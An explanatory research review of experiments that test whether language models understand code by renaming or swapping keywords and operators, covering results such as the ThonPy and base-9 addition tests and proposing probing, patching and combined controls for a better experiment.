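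Christensen and colleagues saw something similar when they tried to add an operation, such as squaring, to a function. RWKV wrote the intended program in 111 of 160 cases. In 48 of the 49 failures, its code included the added operation but applied it incorrectly. A wrong answer in a renaming test therefore doesn't prove that the model failed to represent the new rule.

### An experiment on a renamed language

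To connect the two lines of research, someone would have to examine a model's activations while it reads a program under altered rules. Take the earlier line `s = (s + i)`, where the correct value was 6 under the swap and the usual meaning of `+` gave 14. A researcher could train a probe to read the value of `s` in ordinary programs, then use it unchanged on the swapped one. The possible results would distinguish failures that look identical from outside:

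| Value the probe finds in the middle layers | Model's answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | The model used the ordinary meaning throughout |
| 6 | 14 | The model applied the new rule, but the result did not reach the answer |
| 6 | 6 | The model followed the new rule |

Jin and Rinard's control would help here too. With `s` at 10 and `i` at 4, the researcher could train a new probe to predict 40, the result if `+` meant multiplication. Neither the prompt nor ordinary usage gives `+` that meaning. If the new probe did as well as one trained to predict 6, the probes would probably be doing the arithmetic themselves.

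The next step would be activation patching, which copies activations at one token and layer from one run into another. If copying the plus sign's activations from the swapped prompt into an ordinary one changed the answer from 14 to 6, the model would be storing the new definition at that symbol. With new symbols, the researcher could test whether activations for `★` can replace those for `+`, and whether this works only when the prompt defines `★`. Marinov and colleagues chose their symbols to take one token each, which would help because patching is easiest when both programs have the same number of tokens.

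As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment on a programming language with renamed keywords or operators. In the closest study, *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues wrote 45 short Python functions and made versions in which a name or comment contradicted the code. Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were on average 39.7 percentage points less accurate at predicting the output of the contradictory versions, and many of their errors matched the misleading name or comment.

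Patching showed that the contradiction affected the answer most at the changed word or code in about layer 2, at a few later tokens in layers 10 and 11, and at the end of the prompt in layers 23 to 26. The same method could trace a conflict between a symbol and its definition, but in this study Python's own symbols kept their usual meanings.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) changes what a plus sign means, but in arithmetic prompts rather than programs. The prompt gives examples such as `1+1=3` and `2+2=5`, and the model has to continue the pattern for `3+3`. Current models can do this, and the study uses a form of patching to find the parts of the network responsible. But the model has to infer the change from examples instead of following a stated rule.

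Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, went furthest in separating symbols from fixed meanings. They trained small networks on sequences of equations in which every symbol's meaning changed from one sequence to the next. The networks reached nearly perfect accuracy, even on equations they could not copy from earlier in the sequence. This shows that the kind of network behind most language models can learn to infer a symbol's meaning from context alone. But these networks had no prior to overcome, because no symbol had a fixed meaning during training.

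## What a drop in accuracy shows

The evidence that models rely on surface syntax comes from test scores, since nobody appears to have traced a redefined operator through a model's activations. Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude from their scores that models "often rely on pretrained lexical associations", that is, on what the symbols usually mean. But accuracy can fall for other reasons. The two C\* studies give grounds for caution, because new symbols did less harm than the swap when models ran programs but more harm, at the median, when models judged them. The models and details differed, but if the drops measured only reliance on spelling, which change did more harm should not depend so much on the task.

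### When the usual meaning gets in the way

A model that is able to follow a new rule can still make mistakes because its prior, learned from the usual meanings of keywords and operators, interferes. QwQ 32B seems to be an example, since it handled most of the swapped hand-written programs correctly under K rules but very few under small-step rules.

The wrong answers can reveal this kind of interference. In *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) made one small change to each Python program in a set, such as replacing `a + b` with `a - b` or `continue` with `break`, and asked models for the changed program's output. They counted an answer as a reversion if it gave the original program's output. To keep the difficulty similar, they chose changes that left the program running mostly the same lines.

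The tests covered ten models released between November 2023 and March 2025. On common list functions such as sorting and searching, the earlier models often reverted. The latest reasoning models, including QwQ and o3-mini, got nearly all the changed programs right and hardly ever reverted.

Yet both models lost much of their accuracy in the small-step swap. Recitation is an unlikely cause, because both evidently read Yang and colleagues' changed programs closely instead of reciting the familiar ones. Those programs were ordinary Python, in which the minus sign still subtracted, so a prior about what the operators mean fits the drop better.

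For swaps, the researcher could similarly count the wrong answers that match the result under the usual meanings. Some would match by coincidence, because many programs end with small numbers such as 0 or 1, so the researcher would also need to count matches with a decoy, such as the result if `+` meant multiplication. If wrong answers match the usual result much more often than the decoy, the prior is interfering. But a low count would not rule out interference, because a model that adds on one line and correctly subtracts on the next ends up with a number that matches neither reading. Only its intermediate values would show what happened.

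### Whether the model knows the rule

A model may also fail because it never found or understood the new definition. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) controls for this with a comprehension check. The study took eleven tasks that models did well and changed a standard assumption in each. For example, models had to add in base 9 instead of base 10, or judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped.

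ThonPy is an invented programming language that is identical to Python except that it counts positions in a list or text from one instead of zero. In Python, `"qrstu"[4]` is `u`, because `q` has position 0. In ThonPy it is `t`. The program text stays the same but the correct answer changes, as in a swap that changes only the rules.

The main test asked for the output of short HumanEval programs. Wu and colleagues removed the descriptions and function names, which no longer fitted what the programs did. They kept only the 113 test cases where the two ways of counting give different outputs, so a model that ignored the new rule and made no other mistake would score zero. The comprehension check consisted of 750 small questions like the one about `"qrstu"`, with five after each program. These are the percentages correct with chain-of-thought:

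| Model | Programs, Python | Programs, ThonPy | Check, Python | Check, ThonPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 99.7 | 90.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.0 | 10.6 | 94.1 | 25.9 |
| Claude 1.3 | 36.3 | 6.2 | 85.1 | 37.3 |

GPT-3.5 and Claude mostly failed to apply the new rule even once, so their low scores on whole programs are weak evidence about their reasoning. GPT-4 could usually apply it. Wu and colleagues argue that when a model can apply the rule, any remaining drop in accuracy shows a limit in its general ability to do the task.

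GPT-4's 90.9% on the check shows that it knew the rule, but not that it could apply the rule reliably enough to run a program. A program may look up many positions, and a single mistake can make the output wrong. If each lookup had an independent 90.9% chance of being right, about eleven lookups would lower accuracy from 73.5% to 24.8%, and a loop over a dozen items does that many.

All three models are long out of date, but the design is still useful. Thimmaiah and colleagues' multiple-choice questions serve a similar purpose, though they only require a model to recognize a rule. If `+` and `-` are swapped, for example, a stricter check would add questions such as `7 + 2`, where the answer should be 5, to the same prompt as the program and require nearly perfect scores.

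Another control is to repeat each definition beside the line that uses it. If accuracy with new symbols recovers, the model was having trouble finding the definition. Recovery would be harder to interpret when familiar symbols have swapped meanings, because a reminder also helps a model avoid applying the usual meanings.

### Longer input

Rare symbols make a program longer for the model. Thimmaiah and colleagues counted tokens with GPT-4o-mini's tokenizer and found these medians:

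| Programs | Ordinary spelling | Swap | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 81 | 81 | 142 |
| Translated by a model | 538 | 538 | 873 |
| Random | 9,183 | 9,183 | 19,016 |

The swap adds no tokens, so length cannot explain why it lowered scores. Length could still explain the drop with new symbols in the random programs, where the text more than doubles and GPT-5-mini lost 32 points with small-step rules. Single-token symbols did not help in a rerun, but the rerun covered only the short hand-written programs and one weak model.

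One way to test the effect of length is to give the variables in the ordinary version longer meaningless names, so that both versions have the same number of tokens. This would spread the extra tokens through the program, much as the rare symbols do. If lengthening a random program this way lowered GPT-5-mini's score by about as much as the new symbols did, length alone could explain the loss. But long names may cause other problems, so it is cleaner to choose new symbols that each take one token in every model under test.

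### Lack of practice

Models have had almost no practice with code in which the plus sign means subtraction. Unlike an interpreter, a system that learns from examples might need practice with a new definition, even if it has a general method for running programs.

Wu and colleagues' arithmetic task gives some idea of how much practice can matter. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers in five bases, with chain-of-thought and with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the percentages correct:

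| Worked examples | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| 1 | 97.3 | 48.1 | 99.7 | 25.7 | 49.1 |
| 4 | 99.4 | 79.7 | 99.9 | 68.4 | 70.6 |
| 16 | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

Without examples, GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to ten but rare. Familiarity therefore seems to matter more than similarity to the usual case. Giving it sixteen examples cut the accuracy gap between base 9 and base 10 from about 60 points to 11.5.

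Wu and colleagues stress that a gap remained and that the gains were levelling off, but most of the original gap disappeared without any change to the model. Examples also make the rule clearer, so practice may not explain all of the improvement.

A model that needs practice with new symbols relies partly on surface syntax, but the amount of practice matters. If sixteen examples restore its accuracy, it probably has a general procedure that it can apply to new symbols, whereas a model that needs thousands of programs may be learning each language almost separately.

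A researcher could test this further by fine-tuning a model on programs under ten different renaming maps and testing it on an eleventh. Improvement only on the ten would suggest that the model had learned ten more sets of spellings, while improvement on the eleventh would suggest that it had become better at using whatever map the prompt supplies.

### Small errors that add up

To predict a program's final values, a model has to get a whole series of steps right. If each step has the same chance *p* of being right and mistakes are independent, the chance of getting through *n* steps without one is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. Thimmaiah and colleagues' hand-written programs have a median execution record of 20 steps, and the translated ones 180:

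| Chance that a step is right | 20 steps | 180 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 98% | 84% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 16% |

The same slight loss of reliability lowers accuracy by 16 points on the short programs and 68 points on the long ones. A large drop on long programs may therefore come from a model that follows the new rules 99% of the time.

The formula can also estimate the error rate per step from accuracy. With small-step rules, new symbols lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 95% to 90% on the translated programs and from 55% to 23% on the random ones, which have a median of 190 steps. These drops correspond to a rise in errors per step from about 0.03% to 0.06% on the translated programs and from 0.3% to 0.8% on the random ones. The rate roughly doubled, or rose slightly more, in both cases, so the new symbols may have been about equally disruptive even though accuracy fell by 5 points in one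 case and 32 in the other.

This formula is only a rough approximation. GPT-5-mini made about ten times as many errors per step in the random programs as in the translated ones, even with ordinary spelling and almost the same number of steps. It also had to find the right lines in a text several times as long, which the formula doesn't include. Real mistakes can come in clusters or have no effect on the final answer.

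Wu and colleagues' addition tests show a similar pattern. In base 9 without worked examples, GPT-4 got 38.6% of two-digit sums right, 32.2% of three-digit sums and 14.6% of four-digit sums. A constant 62% chance of getting each digit right would give 38%, 24% and 15%, which is close to the first and last figures but below the middle one. Accuracy in base 10 fell more slowly, from 98.2% to 83.4%, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that the model had memorised sums. A higher but imperfect accuracy per digit could also produce a slow decline.

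An accumulation of small errors cannot explain the largest losses in the swap. For QwQ to fall from 98% to 7% on programs with 20 steps, its error rate would have to rise from about one in 1,000 steps to one in eight. GPT-5-mini's fall from 100% to 79% requires only about one error in 85 steps. Those errors may still come from the model falling back on the usual meaning, so accumulation can explain the size of a drop even if a prior causes the errors.

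A researcher can measure errors per step by giving the model the correct value of every variable before a line and asking only for the values after it. Multiplying the accuracies for each step gives a predicted accuracy for the whole program. If the model does much worse than that on complete runs, it has trouble keeping track of values across steps, in addition to any trouble with the definitions.

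### What a model that copes may be doing

A high score doesn't necessarily show that a model understands the new rules. The model can use them like a word list to translate the program back into ordinary symbols, or have a script do it, without reasoning in the new language.

Wu and colleagues recognized this shortcut in their logic task, where they made sensible premises false by replacing words. If "headphones" replaces "dogs" throughout, a model can change the word back and solve the familiar problem, perhaps from memory. ThonPy is harder to reverse because subtracting one from every index works for lists but not for Python's dictionaries, which look up values by arbitrary keys instead of positions.

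Translating back still takes some rule-following, because in a swap the model has to use the supplied definition of every operator and ignore the usual one. A high score under a swap is therefore good evidence that a model can override its priors about symbols, provided the answers depend on those symbols. In PrEx they often don't, and a model that ignored the swap could still score about 83%. A high score is much weaker evidence that the model can work with unfamiliar operations, since after translation it only needs ordinary ones.

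A model may also recognize a program by its structure, since a sorting routine has much the same form whatever its keywords and operators are called. A model that recalls the program's usual result will still be right if the text was rewritten to match the new rules. But recall can give the wrong answer when the rules change and the text doesn't, so success on that kind of swap is harder to attribute to memory.

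### Measuring memory directly

Renaming tests assume that changing the spelling of code makes it harder to recall. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues showed in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (June 2026) that models can also remember what a program does and reproduce it in different code.

The researchers compared two versions of the same open model, saved before and after it trained on a collection of code. Each version received the first line of a function from the collection, along with some of the code before it, and had to write the rest of the function. A coding agent ran the original and both attempts on about ten inputs. The researchers counted a function as memorised in this sense if the later version's code gave the same results as the original on at least 80% of the inputs, its text differed clearly from the original, and the earlier version's code did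 not pass the same test.

This happened for 0.3% to 3.4% of the functions, depending on the model and collection. Comparing the text alone would have missed over 90% of the functions that the agent's tests flagged. In one example, OLMo-3 32B reproduced hard-coded rules from its training data in a reorganized form that agreed with the original on 80% of inputs, while the earlier version agreed on none.

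The percentages do not describe code in general, because the researchers selected functions with distinctive logic that an owner might want to protect. Some of the code had also appeared in the earlier version's training, so the comparison can miss what the model already remembered. The models saw the original function names and wrote in ordinary programming languages. The study shows that a model can write remembered code in a different form, but not that it can recognize a remembered program after its keywords are renamed. Giving renamed programs to both versions of such a model would test that.

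Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, used a less direct measure. They made small changes to prompts that a person would ignore, increased them step by step, and took the largest drop in performance between consecutive steps as a sign of memorisation. Memorisation scores varied widely across eight open models and 19 benchmarks. StarCoder reached 0.8 on one set of programming problems, while QwenCoder mostly stayed below 0.4.

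Defects4J, the old collection of Java bugs, scored only 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for other repair benchmarks. Djiré and colleagues suggest that models generalise on it instead of reciting, but De Koning and colleagues had found signs of memorisation on the same collection. The results may be compatible, since a model that remembers the logic of a repair could easily reproduce it despite small changes to the prompt. Djiré and colleagues also concede that a steep drop may come from a gap in the model's knowledge instead of memorisation. Their measure is therefore open to much the same alternative explanations as a renaming test.

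*Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, October 2026) distinguishes three ways for a model to produce a well-known algorithm. It can recite a stored text, retrieve the algorithm's structure and write it out afresh, or work out a solution from the problem. Recitation should fail when the wording changes, but retrieval may still work with some loss of accuracy. A model that handles a renamed sorting routine may therefore be retrieving what it knows about sorting.

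Maveli and colleagues' benchmark has 599 problems on 77 kinds of classic task in seven programming languages. Fifteen models with 7 to 34 billion parameters solved 41.2% of the problems on average. For the same model and algorithm, accuracy could fall by more than 10 percentage points when the input described a network as a table instead of a list of connections. They attribute such losses to retrieval that depends on surface form. But they had no version of each model that had never seen the algorithms, so their scores cannot separate retrieval from reasoning. Reading a table also requires somewhat different code, which might explain part of the drop.

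### People and random keywords

People also do worse with unfamiliar keywords, which casts doubt on the claim that understanding should survive renaming. In *An empirical comparison of the accuracy rates of novices*, Stefik, Siebert and colleagues (2011) compared beginners using Perl, Quorum and Randomo. Quorum is the team's own language, with keywords chosen partly from surveys of what novices find intuitive. To make Randomo, which was meant to work like a placebo in a medical trial, they replaced most of Quorum's keywords with random characters, so that `if` became `:`, for instance. Randomo kept the ordinary signs for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

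Stefik and Siebert (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation into Programming Language Syntax*, reported an expanded analysis of that comparison and a larger experiment with six languages. The participants had never programmed. They received sample programs without an explanation of each line and had six to ten minutes to write each of six short programs, the last three without the samples. The scores give the average share of a program's parts that participants got right:

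| Language | First experiment, 18 people | Second experiment, 72 people |
|---|---|---|
| Ruby | not tested | 55.8% |
| Python | not tested | 52.8% |
| Quorum | 62.8% | 50.8% |
| Perl | 43.2% | 42.9% |
| Java | not tested | 39.6% |
| Randomo | 34.1% | 34.4% |

The comparison between Quorum and Randomo comes closest to a pure renaming. People using Randomo, which has random keywords, scored 29 points lower than those using Quorum in the first experiment and 16 points lower in the second. Both differences were statistically significant. People using Perl or Java did not score significantly higher than those using Randomo, but with only 11 to 13 people per language, the second experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

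The beginners also already had expectations about notation. In the one task that required an equality test, 67% of the Quorum group in the second experiment correctly used a single equals sign, which they would have known from school. Only one of the 48 people using Perl, Java, Python or Ruby correctly used `==`. Randomo's `!` did no worse, with one correct answer out of 12.

These results show that a drop in accuracy after renaming does not prove a lack of understanding. If it did, the Randomo group would have to be worse at logic than the Quorum group, even though the researchers assigned people to the groups at random. But the experiments are a poor guide to how people would do in the C\* tests. The beginners had to guess what the keywords meant from examples, while the models received complete definitions. The beginners also had to write programs instead of running them, and they had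 no programming habits to unlearn.

Wu and colleagues suggest that people can adapt to new conditions if they have enough time to reason and revise, even if they make more mistakes when hurried. If so, someone who understands a program should still be able to follow it after renaming, given the definitions and time to check each step. A reasoning model with the full rules in its prompt works under roughly those conditions, so QwQ's sharp drop in accuracy in the swap is stronger evidence of a lack of understanding than a failure by a model that had to answer at once. A proper comparison with people would give experienced C programmers the same rules and programs, with no time limit.

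### Combining the controls

A better experiment would use several versions of each program. In the first three, the text and rules change together, so the calculation stays the same:

| Version | What `a + b` becomes | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | `a + b` | Accuracy with the full rules and familiar symbols |
| New symbols | `a ★ b` | The use of definitions without a conflicting prior |
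| Swap | `a - b` | The use of definitions against a prior |
| New operation | `a ★ b`, where `★` means twice `a` plus `b` | The use of a rule that no familiar symbol can replace |

Every new symbol should be one token in the tested model, so that all versions are equally long. The programs should be new, and each should give a different result under the usual meanings than under the changed ones, as in Wu and colleagues' test cases. The model should not have tools, because it could use a script to translate the programs back. Each prompt should include a few one-line questions about the definitions.

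Suppose a model scores 95% on the ordinary version, 85% with new symbols and 40% in the swap. With sixteen worked examples, it scores 95%, 93% and 55%. The examples recover most of the loss from new symbols, so lack of practice probably caused that loss. Accuracy in the swap is still 40 points below the ordinary version. If the model answers the one-line questions correctly and most of its wrong results match the usual meanings, interference from a prior is the best explanation. If the wrong results don't match any identifiable rule, accumulated slips become more likely.

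Running the same loops for 20, 60 and 180 steps would test whether the model makes occasional slips. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it should get about 82%, 55% and 16% of the programs right. A model that consistently uses the wrong meaning for a keyword or operator should fail even on the short runs.

The experiment would also need more programs in each set than the C\* studies had. With 162 programs, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and with 600 the margin is still 4.

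The new operation has a different correct answer, so it needs its own baseline, a program that writes the calculation as `(2 * a) + b` in ordinary symbols. If a model does well in the swap but much worse with the new operation than on this baseline, it probably can translate symbols but has trouble applying an unfamiliar rule.
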